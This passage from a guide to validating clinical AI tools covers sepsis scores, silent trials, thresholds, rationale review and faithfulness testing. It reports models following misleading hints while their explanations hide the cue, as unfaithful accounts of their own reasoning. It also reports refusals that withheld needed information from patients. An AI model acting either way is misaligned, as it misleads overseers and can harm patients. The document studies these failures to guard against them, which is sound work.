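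Past records also make it easier to find enough examples of rare situations, which could take years to collect from new patients. For example, the hospital could pull every chart in which a note mentions a serious penicillin reaction but the allergy list is blank, run the antibiotic advice tool on each, and count how many times it recommends a penicillin.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on live data but the treating clinicians don't see its output. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, list what a silent trial can test that past records can't: whether the system finds eligible patients in real time, can get the data it needs, and returns results soon enough to be useful.

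Performance can also drop sharply at this stage. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine, in infants. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in a silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

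Results from a silent trial, or "shadow mode", can also guide the tool's setup. In an NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used such results to choose configuration settings and prepare the safety documents.

The trial should last until it has covered enough cases, however many weeks that takes. At a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, it takes about 5,000 patients to get 100 cases. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers conduct silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines for them. A hospital should therefore write its own protocol before the trial starts, specifying the tool's version, the outcome, the reviewers and what a reviewer must do if they notice a patient in danger.

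A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the tool. It may also miss practical problems, as happened at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that reviews a visit and shows green, yellow or red alerts. Staff learned only by shadowing clinicians during live use that slow systems were delaying the tool's feedback for many of them. Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so that it could compare what clinicians did after seeing a warning with what others did when the tool would have warned them.

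### Choosing the alert threshold and comparing subgroups

The alert threshold is the score at which the tool interrupts someone. Lowering it catches more cases but produces more false alerts. In the 5% example above, suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% and cut specificity from 90% to 80%. The tool would find 50 more cases and raise 950 more false alerts, or 19 for every extra case. The committee and the nurses who would answer the alerts have to decide together whether finding the extra cases justifies the extra false alerts.

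A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. The version 2 threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

It also matters whether a vendor counts patients or individual scores, because a patient who stays for days may receive hundreds of scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for lacking a comprehensive approach to validation, and many of them count only patients. With version 2, staff at the four health systems would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 alerts to find one that occurred at any point in the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced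 the total number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

Subgroup checks repeat the same counts at the chosen threshold for different kinds of patient. The four-system study found no major sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently made version 2 more or less accurate. Clinical differences can matter as much. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the Epic model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The checklist also covers whether some groups have more missing or poorer data. For the antibiotic advice, the hospital might look separately at patients who transferred from elsewhere or needed an interpreter, because their allergy histories are more likely to be incomplete.

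Performance estimates from small groups are unreliable. If the tool catches 8 of 10 septic patients in one group and 6 of 10 in another, chance could easily explain the difference. The committee should record such a result as unknown and keep collecting data, because the result doesn't show that the tool works equally well in both groups.

### Go-live and stop criteria

The committee should set its criteria before it sees the results, when it is less tempted to accept whatever the tool achieved. The criteria below are an example for the invented hospital. The numbers are illustrative, and each hospital would have to choose its own.

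| What the hospital measures | Go live if | Switch off if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the warning before clinicians act | At least 60% | Below 50% over a quarter |
| Positive predictive value of the warning | At least 20% | Below 12% over a month |
| Outputs that arrive within five minutes of new data | At least 95% | Below 90% on any day |
| Penicillins recommended despite a documented serious allergy | None in 300 test charts | One confirmed case |

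If a tool makes none of the errors in the last row across 300 charts, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%. That is one reason to begin on a single ward and have a pharmacist check each order there.

The Coalition for Health AI also asks whether the tool improves on existing practice, whether a simpler alternative would do as well, and what staff will do if it fails.

Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced in September 2025 that it was expanding its use of Bayesian Health's sepsis software, which was already running at 13 of its hospitals. Two hospitals had taken part in pilots. At one of them, Fairview Hospital, staff used the software on more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025. The Clinic reported a tenfold decrease in false alerts, a 46% increase in identified cases and a sevenfold rise in cases flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, all compared with older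 tools based on fixed criteria.

These figures come from a press release by the Clinic, which has invested in Bayesian Health and may profit from its sales. The release gives ratios without the underlying counts, so readers can't calculate the software's positive predictive value. If the old tools produced 100 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, the new software would produce 146 true and 500 false, a positive predictive value of 23%. If the old tools produced 100 true alerts but only 900 false ones, the value would be 62%. The release also attributes the results to a "pre-clinical alert comparison" without explaining the term, so it is unclear whether clinicians could see the alerts. FDA has cleared the software, according to the vendor's announcement, BioSpace's *Bayesian Health Receives First Ever FDA Clearance for Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, but the clearance is not a substitute for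 the missing Fairview counts.

The Clinic tested the tool in its own hospitals, compared it with what they already used and measured whether alerts came before treatment. The results for Epic's version 2 look less impressive, but the published evidence for it is much stronger because the researchers reported their definitions, counts and uncertainty for each site.

### Repeating the tests after an update

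A validation result applies to one version of a tool connected to one set of data feeds. Changes to the tool or to the hospital's data, such as a new laboratory method or a redesigned nursing form, can make the result obsolete. The Coalition for Health AI therefore repeats its last checkpoint periodically while the tool is in use. It is hard to say how well hospitals do this, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed tools, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

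The hospital can retest a new version without repeating every earlier test. It can keep a fixed set of past charts, run the new version on them and have a clinician read every case in which the output changed. If the changes look acceptable, the new version can run silently while clinicians still see the old one's output. Comparing the two versions this way will tend to favour the old one if its alerts prompt cultures and antibiotics that are then used to help define who had sepsis.

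The hospital must also choose the alert threshold again when it upgrades the model. Michigan's researchers used a score of 6 as the threshold for version 1, but version 2 reached 60% sensitivity there at a score of 14. At 14, version 2 flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Leaving the threshold at 6 would have flagged even more of them.

### What changes with language models

Software can compare a risk score with an outcome, but clinicians have to read and grade written advice. For each test chart, two clinicians can independently grade key parts such as the diagnosis, the drug, the dose and any important omission, and a third can settle disagreements. The hospital should report serious errors separately from the average score, because a tool that gives excellent advice on 98 charts and recommends a dangerous drug on two would still have a high average. The rationale that accompanies the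 advice needs separate tests for clinical accuracy and faithfulness.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, because they usually choose each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. If the tool recommends a penicillin for the woman in one run out of ten, on average, a single test would miss the error 90% of the time. Ten runs would have a 65% chance of catching it at least once, and twenty runs would have an 88% chance. Since that much repetition is expensive, it makes sense to reserve it for charts in which an error could kill someone. Testers should also vary the chart's wording, for example by replacing "anaphylaxis after penicillin" with "PCN – anaphylaxis".

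Updates can be hard to notice because a vendor can change the model or its instructions without changing the screen. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that the documents the model retrieves can change too. It recommends running high-risk uses in shadow mode first, and introducing features that directly influence users through limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance.

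A contract that requires notice of updates helps only if the vendor complies, so the hospital also needs its own way to detect them. It can log the model's version with every output and rerun a small set of invented charts, including the woman's, every week. The tool's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so staff first need to know by how much. If the tool recommended a penicillin for her in none of 50 runs last month and in six of 50 this week, something has probably changed, even if the vendor hasn't reported an update.

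### Hospitals without a data-science team

For many hospitals, this is an unrealistic amount of work. The Coalition for Health AI's first readiness checklist alone has more than 140 questions. The coalition doesn't expect every organisation to satisfy all of them and says that smaller ones may need outside experts.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. If 2% of a hospital's 2,000 eligible patients a year have sepsis, it has 40 sepsis cases. If the tool catches 32 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

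Some useful tests need only clinicians and a spreadsheet. The vendor runs the tool silently, and two clinicians review 100 consecutive alerts. If 20 are correct, the tool's actual positive predictive value probably lies between 13% and 29%. That range is wide, but it would refute a vendor's claim that half the alerts are correct. To look for missed cases, the clinicians can list every patient treated for sepsis in the same weeks and count those who had no alert before treatment. This count won't include patients whose sepsis both the tool and the staff missed.

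Sharing the work would help with the rest. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Content documentation* offers testing frameworks for particular uses under an open licence, so a hospital doesn't have to invent its own measures. Hospitals can also share software. Campanella and colleagues built a reusable system for silent trials of tools that analyse pathology slides, and ran it at three institutions. In the four-system study of Epic's model, each site analysed its own patients' data and the researchers pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals could do the same with one shared analyst. Together they would have enough cases to compare subgroups, and more influence over a vendor than any single hospital has.

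A shared testing service would still leave some work to each hospital. Campanella and colleagues say that every new site has to build and validate its own data connections, and that their three deployments mainly showed technical feasibility. Pooled results can also hide poor performance at one hospital. Michigan and Emory would have needed different thresholds even if one service had tested the tool at both. A service that depends on vendors' fees also has a reason not to fail their products.

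It makes most sense for the shared service to run the large tests on past records, the subgroup comparisons, the repeated language-model runs and the retests after updates. Each hospital would then check its own data feeds, run a short silent trial and choose its own threshold. For example, a shared service might find that the tool correctly handles penicillin allergies that appear in the allergy list, but only the woman's own hospital could discover that her allergy never reached the list.

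## Checking whether the displayed reasoning is clinically accurate

A written rationale can contain several true statements and one dangerous falsehood, such as "no known allergies" in the penicillin case. To catch it, a reviewer has to split the rationale into separate claims and check each one.

### Splitting a rationale into claims

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) split summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements. Clinicians had written some of the summaries and a language model had written the others. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's notes and marked it "supported", "not supported" if the notes contradicted it or backed only part of it, or "not addressed" if the notes never mentioned it. A contradicted statement needs correcting, but an unmentioned one may be either invented or new information, so someone may have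 to ask the patient.

Single claims were easier to judge than whole sentences, which can be only partly true. For text written by the language model, clinicians agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of sentences.

Suppose the tool's full rationale for the 68-year-old woman reads: "Fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate suggest sepsis. No known allergies. Start piperacillin-tazobactam, as the hospital's sepsis guideline recommends."

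| Claim | Kind | What the reviewer checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate | Chart fact | Vital signs and laboratory results | Supported |
| These findings suggest sepsis | Inference | Whether the findings justify it | Sound |
| She has no known allergies | Chart fact | The allergy list, old notes and letters | False |
| The guideline recommends piperacillin-tazobactam | Cited source | The current guideline, including its exceptions | True in general, but the guideline excludes patients with a serious penicillin allergy |
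| She should receive piperacillin-tazobactam | Inference | Whether it follows from the true facts | Unsound and dangerous |
| Nothing about anaphylaxis or another antibiotic | Omission | A list of what a safe answer must contain | Serious |

When one mistake causes several rows to fail, Jiang and colleagues advise raters to record it once and note every score it affects, so that it does not look like several independent mistakes.

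Reviewers need the patient's record to check whether the displayed reasoning states the facts in the chart correctly. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two physicians looked for inaccuracies and false logic in 100 rationales from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without seeing the exam questions it was answering. Reviewers using this method can catch a false statement about a drug, but they would miss an incorrect "no known allergies" because they couldn't compare it with the patient's record.

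The record can also be wrong or out of date. If an allergy clinic had tested the woman last year and ruled out a penicillin allergy, reviewers could no longer rely on the old note. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no instrument that tests whether a model detects that a later entry replaces an earlier one. The hospital's reviewers therefore have to look for the latest reliable entry themselves.

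An inference only has to be clinically defensible, but reviewers should pay particular attention to claims about causes. One summary in Chung and colleagues' study stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. He had septic shock and they intubated him, but according to the notes they did it for a procedure. Reviewers should also check whether the rationale changes how certain a diagnosis is. *A rubric landscape* describes a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. If "possible pneumonia" in the chart becomes "pneumonia" in the rationale, the reviewer should mark the claim as only partly supported.

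### Checking cited sources

A citation makes a rationale look better supported, but a reviewer still has to open the source. The reviewer first checks that it exists and is the current version, then reads the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim and applies to this patient. The guideline in the example meets every criterion except applying to the patient, so a reviewer who confirmed only that the link worked would have approved it.

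Published tests of clinical tools don't necessarily check the reasoning a tool displays. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering, and found that they did better than general-purpose language models. But the researchers judged only the advice, not the citations, so a hospital can't infer from such a result that the cited papers support what the tool attributes to them.

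If the tool draws on a small library, staff can list every source it cited during the silent trial, confirm each source's version once, and then compare individual claims with the cited passages. If the tool searches the open literature, they will have to check a sample of the citations.

### Finding omissions that matter

Nothing on the screen alerts a reviewer to a missing statement, yet omissions may be the more dangerous kind of error. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and the four clinical tools on cases based on real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if someone had applied it directly. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, so the true share may be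 somewhat lower. The cases were mostly low-acuity outpatient questions, which are very different from sepsis.

To find omissions, clinicians need to list what a safe answer must contain before they read the tool's output. For the woman, the list might include early antibiotics, blood cultures, the anaphylaxis and a drug that isn't a penicillin. The list should allow for reasonable alternatives, since several antibiotics could suit her. It should also leave out points that wouldn't change anyone's decision, because a rationale that covered everything would be too long to read in an emergency.

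Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) used such a list in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital without vascular surgeons. The researchers derived 184 pass-or-fail criteria from the clinicians' ideal answers and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). They then gave the scenarios to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without search or other tools.

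| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% to 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% to 41.7% |

All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one scenario, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against ongoing fluid overload. All three kept the admission diagnosis of heart failure and didn't account for the drop. In another scenario, involving a patient with a ruptured aorta, no model stated that staff shouldn't attempt resuscitation if the patient went into cardiac arrest during transfer.

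Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, but they base that conclusion on only 11 criteria with weights of 1 or 2. The models did about equally badly on weights 3, 4 and 5. The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%. One scenario, about pre-eclampsia in a woman with asthma, accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that all three models missed. Without that scenario, all three missed the same 22 of the remaining 70, or 31%. A hospital therefore can't use the study to estimate how often a model omits something critical in ordinary cases. The models met every criterion for style and seven of the eight for following instructions, so the study does show that a well-formatted answer can lack the essential point.

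### A review that a hospital can carry out

The hospital can take its cases from the silent trial. It might draw 300 outputs at random to estimate how often serious errors occur, and add 100 from groups in which errors are more likely or more dangerous. These groups could include patients whose allergies appear only in notes, patients with failing kidneys and patients who have just transferred from another hospital. Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing a sample of cases can't reliably detect rare but severe failures, which is the reason for adding the second sample. The committee should report the two samples separately, because combining them would exaggerate the overall error rate.

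Two clinicians, perhaps a physician and a pharmacist, independently grade every error as no, minor, moderate or severe harm, based on what could happen if someone believed it. A misstated age might be harmless, while "no known allergies" would be graded severe for this woman.

The committee also needs a rule for disagreements about severity. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action and treated an error as severe only if all three agreed, otherwise lowering it by one grade. This is sensible for comparing models, because one unusually harsh rater can't change the ranking. A hospital looking for dangers should instead send a case to a third clinician whenever either reviewer grades an error as severe.

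The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when serious errors are rare. Suppose each reviewer finds a severe error in 15 of the 300 random cases, but only five of those cases are the same. They agree on 280 of 300 cases, or 93%, because most cases have nothing wrong with them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

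If each reviewer flagged 5% of cases at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of cases. Observed agreement was 93.3%, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 25 cases that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only five.

This low figure could mean that many of the flags are false alarms, or that both reviewers miss many errors. If all 25 flags are correct and the reviewers miss errors independently, each finds only a third of the errors the other finds. There would then be about 45 severe errors in total, including 20 that neither reviewer noticed. The third clinician's rulings on the disputed cases help show which explanation is more likely.

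In Chung and colleagues' study, three clinicians reviewed claims from a language model and rarely all agreed that a claim was unsupported. Their agreement was 88.5% across all claims, but 34.0% across those that at least one of them marked "not supported". Some of that drop is inevitable, because the smaller group leaves out every claim that all three accepted.

Measured agreement between evaluators also depends on the statistic used. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators scored GPT-4's reasoning on exam questions. Their agreement was 0.225 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.924 by Gwet's AC2. The two measures treat chance agreement differently when most scores are at the top of the scale, as they were here. A hospital should therefore report the actual counts alongside whichever measure it chooses.

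### What 300 clean cases can establish

The 1% limit given earlier for 300 clean test charts also applies if the reviewers find no severe error in the 300 random cases. It comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

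If a sample contains no severe errors, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate is about three divided by the number of cases. With 300 cases, the bound is 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 50 severe errors a year at a hospital where the tool produces 5,000 rationales annually. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. For the 100 high-risk cases, the bound is 3%, and it applies only to patients like those in the sample.

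The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every severe error. If they miss one in five, the upper bound for 300 clean cases rises to about 1.25%.

Checking every claim takes a long time. Clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements. Three people judged each statement, so each judgement took about 2.4 minutes. At that speed, two reviewers checking ten claims in each of 300 cases would need about 240 hours in total. The hospital could save time by having both reviewers check the claims that affect treatment, such as those about allergies, kidney function and current drugs, and only one reviewer check the rest.

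### Why a dangerous error can't be averaged away

Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. This weighting suits a ranking of models, but a system that makes severe errors can still get a high average score if enough of its other advice is good.

*A rubric landscape* proposes capping the score when an answer omits something critical to safety, and Jiang and colleagues use a separate flag for such errors. The hospital can apply a simple version of this idea by failing any case with a confirmed severe error, whatever its other scores, and keeping the function responsible turned off until someone has found the cause and retested the function.

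If a hospital can switch off a faulty function, it should do so, even if the fault produced only one severe error in a large sample. Before rejecting the tool permanently, though, the hospital should consider that clinicians also make severe errors and that, in Wu and colleagues' cases, doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm 37% of the time, more than any of the AI systems.

### What existing scoring instruments measure

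Vendors may cite scores from published instruments, most of which have a different purpose from the review above. R-IDEA, for example, is a ten-point scale that teachers in medical education use to score trainees' admission notes. It covers the summary of the patient, the possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one and the alternatives. Trained raters can apply it consistently, but a well-written note can still contain errors.

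Stephanie Cabral and colleagues used R-IDEA to score the reasoning of GPT-4 and physicians in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). According to HealthDay (2024), GPT-4 had a median score of 10, against 9 for senior physicians and 8 for residents. But MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports that GPT-4 had more instances of incorrect reasoning than the physicians. A vendor could truthfully advertise GPT-4's higher score without mentioning these errors.

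OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written with the help of 262 physicians. Each criterion is specific to one conversation, and responses can lose points for harmful content. MedR-Bench compares a model's written reasoning with reference reasoning from 1,453 published patient cases. In a script concordance test, the test-taker is given a new finding and rates how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of a hypothesis. The rating is then compared with those of an expert panel. *A rubric landscape* describes a study in which ten models did worse on these tests than on ordinary medical exams and chose the most extreme ratings too often.

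| Instrument | What it measures | In the penicillin case |
|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA | How well a note explains the diagnosis | Could reward the account of sepsis and ignore the drug |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets criteria written for that conversation | Would catch the error if someone had written a criterion about the allergy |
| MedR-Bench | Whether written reasoning matches a reference | Would catch a missing allergy check if the reference included one |
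| Script concordance test | Whether new evidence shifts a judgement appropriately | Could test how the old note changes the choice of drug, but not whether the rationale is true |

The hospital would have to build its own case to use any of these instruments to check the tool's rationale against the woman's record. HealthBench's format is the easiest to copy, but clinicians have to review the criteria for each case. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians assessed 71 criteria designed to penalise unsafe behaviour and kept only 27 as relevant. Irrelevant penalties waste reviewers' time and may distract them from a real danger.

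Vendors also cite exam results, which are even weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both versions of those 68 questions.

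All six models did worse on the altered questions, with accuracy dropping by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through the medicine would have rejected the wrong options in both versions, so the drop suggests the models partly relied on familiar patterns.

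Another explanation is that models learned from ordinary exams that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much the new wording would have affected physicians. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and the two designed for reasoning lost the least accuracy. Still, Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in newer systems. The advice of every model they tested got worse when they changed case details that shouldn't have affected it.

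A hospital can adapt Bedi and colleagues' test to its own tool. Staff could give the antibiotic function a test chart for a patient who can't safely take any drug on its list, then check whether the function reports that no listed drug is suitable or recommends the least unsuitable one with a confident rationale.

### Using one language model to grade another

Because manual review is slow, many researchers use a second language model as the grader. It receives the rationale, marking instructions, and the chart or a list of criteria. The main benefit is that once clinicians have written the criteria, the grader can mark thousands of rationales and repeat this after every update.

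The published agreement figures are high. Wu and colleagues' grader reached a kappa of 0.804 with physicians, compared with 0.784 among the physicians themselves. In Ismail and colleagues' study, three models matched the clinicians' marks on 92.8% to 94.6% of criteria. Chance explains only part of that match. The clinicians marked about 38% of criteria as met, so graders that marked the same share at random would have agreed with them about 53% of the time. On that assumption, kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89. However, a clinician reconsidered any mark that at least two of the three graders disputed. If the published figures use the final marks, some of the agreement may come from clinicians changing their marks.

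Chung and colleagues built a grader that searches a patient's notes for relevant facts and then judges each claim. It matched the clinicians' settled verdict on 88.8% of single claims from the language model, and the researchers compare this with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians. This comparison favours the software because a settled verdict, usually a majority vote, removes some individual mistakes. A typical clinician would also agree with that verdict more often than with another clinician.

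The same grader has two weaknesses that matter in the penicillin case. It checks only what the text contains, so it can't detect an omission. It also treats everything in the record as true. If a nurse had once copied "no known allergies" into a note, the grader might find that entry and mark the tool's false statement as supported.

A grader can also agree with clinicians because they are all following the same faulty instructions. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested models on 60 scenarios in which withholding information could cause harm, many of them questions from patients. A structured evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses. A second grader, using a simpler rubric, gave 477 of those responses (86.6%) a score of zero for omission harm. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras concludes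 that the rubric was at fault because it gave low harm scores to refusals that referred the patient to other help. A language model did the structured evaluation, so it doesn't prove that all 551 responses were harmful, but the result shows why a hospital has to validate its criteria as well as its grader.

Staff could test the grader by taking 60 accurate rationales and inserting a serious mistake into 30 of them, such as a false allergy statement, a wrong kidney result or a missing contraindication. They would then count how many of the mistakes the grader catches and how many of the untouched rationales it wrongly flags. Even if it catches all 30 mistakes, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%.

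If the grader performs well enough, clinicians can use it to choose what to review. They read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes, to learn what it misses. They should also check the claims most likely to cause severe harm, even when the grader finds nothing wrong. For antibiotic advice, a pharmacist should compare the recommended drug with the allergy list and the old notes.

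## Testing whether the displayed reasoning is faithful to the output

A rationale can be true in every detail and still have had no effect on the tool's recommendation. Comparing the rationale with the chart can't reveal this, so testers have to change the tool's inputs and see what happens to the output. How much of this testing they need to do depends on where the displayed reasons come from.

### Scores that explain themselves

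An additive risk score needs the least testing, because its explanation is the calculation. Suppose a sepsis score equals 3 × lactate + 0.1 × heart rate + 0.2 × age. If the 68-year-old woman has a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110, she scores 12 + 11 + 13.6 = 36.6. With a lactate of 1, she would have scored 9 points less, which anyone can check with a calculator.

Even an exact list depends on how the factors are ranked. The patient's age comes first if they are ranked by the size of each term in the score. But compared with a typical patient aged 60 with a lactate of 1 and a heart rate of 80, her lactate adds 9 points, her heart rate 3 and her age 1.6. Both lists are faithful, but a nurse can see what is unusual about her only from the second. The hospital should ask the vendor which comparison the screen uses and how much of the score comes from factors the screen leaves out.

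Some researchers conclude that hospitals should prefer tools of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Such models can be less accurate. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis score, which is additive, did worse than version 2 at every site in the four-system study. But version 1 may have had poor weights, so the comparison doesn't show that every additive score would do worse.

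### Estimated contributions and heat maps

For a set of decision trees, SHAP estimates each input's contribution by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how far each one moves the prediction. Suppose a model gives these risks of sepsis:

| Abnormal findings | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Raised lactate only | 15% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% |
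| Both | 40% |

Lactate adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk if it is counted before blood pressure and 30 if it is counted after, so its SHAP value is the average, 20. The value for blood pressure is 15. The two values add up to the full 35-point rise, but they don't show that most of the rise comes from having both findings together. If the blood pressure recovered, the model's prediction would fall from 40% to 15%, but a nurse who reads "blood pressure: +15" might expect it to fall only to 25%.

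If a tool lists the inputs that most affected a patient's score, staff can test that list on a copy of the tool. They set the top-listed input to a normal value and rerun the case, then do the same with an input that isn't on the list. If the unlisted input often changes the score more, the list doesn't reliably show which inputs affect the score most.

Similarly, a heat map is supposed to show which part of an image the software relied on. Testers can check this by covering the coloured region and running the software again, then doing the same with a region of equal size elsewhere. If the finding disappears in 40 of 50 scans when they cover the coloured region but in only 5 when they cover the other one, the map shows where the software found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. When a chest drain lies across the coloured part of a lung, testers need some scans with a drain but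 no disease and others with the disease but no drain to tell which one the software is responding to. Real scans are also better for testing than covered ones, because the software's training may not have included grey rectangles and it could respond to the rectangle itself.

### Ablation, hint and paraphrase tests

No arithmetic connects a language model's written rationale to its answer, so testers have to treat the rationale as a claim and try to refute it. An ablation test removes the evidence that the rationale cites:

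1. Run the tool on a case and save its answer and the items it cites.
2. Remove one cited item from the input and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the tool again and note whether the answer changes.
4. Put the item back and repeat with the next one.

The result for one case is:

share of cited items that matter = (cited items whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all cited items)

If the tool cites five findings and only one of them changes the diagnosis when removed, the share is 1/5, or 20%. Researchers then average the shares over all their cases.

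A hint test adds a misleading cue, such as a sentence stating that option B is correct. Testers count how often the answer changes to B, compared with runs that have no cue. Among the answers that changed, they count how many explanations mention the cue. They need both numbers because leaving the cue out of an explanation is unfaithful only if the cue affected the answer.

A paraphrase test rewords the case without changing any facts and measures how often the answer changes anyway. It doesn't examine the rationale directly, but without it nobody can tell whether an answer changed in the ablation test because an item was missing or because the model is erratic.

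### Results from exam questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the ablation test, the models gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with a short quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. In a separate test, they added a hint that named a wrong option.

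| Model | Redactions that changed the answer | Wrong hints followed | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 85% | 0% |

Accuracy fell from about 90% without hints to between 13% and 26% with wrong ones. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler admissions. The models' reliance on hints is partly unsurprising, since developers train them to follow what the user tells them. But Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint, so answers that disclosed the hint were no safer.

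The study also found that redactions corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong (31% versus 5% for ChatGPT-5). Afolabi and colleagues see this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning, but the 31% is based on only eight questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong.

Bolla and colleagues drew their 150 questions from the same exam collection. They tested GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, and five models that anyone can download. Each model cited five concepts per question. Overall, 23.3% of the cited concepts mattered, ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Concepts that described symptoms mattered least often (19.2%), and anatomical concepts mattered most often (31.8%).

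The study's worked example, the newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, shows how much the results depend on the details of the method. Three of the five cited concepts counted as causal. Two of those, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function, are conclusions about the baby rather than findings in her case, so it is unclear what text the researchers removed to test them.

### What an unchanged answer proves

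Both studies deleted evidence from the question rather than steps from the model's reasoning, so they test whether the cited facts were necessary for the answer, not whether the model used them.

In Afolabi and colleagues' own example, a baby had silver hair and repeated infections, and the model cited "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers redacted those words, but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. An unchanged answer would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the infections influenced it.

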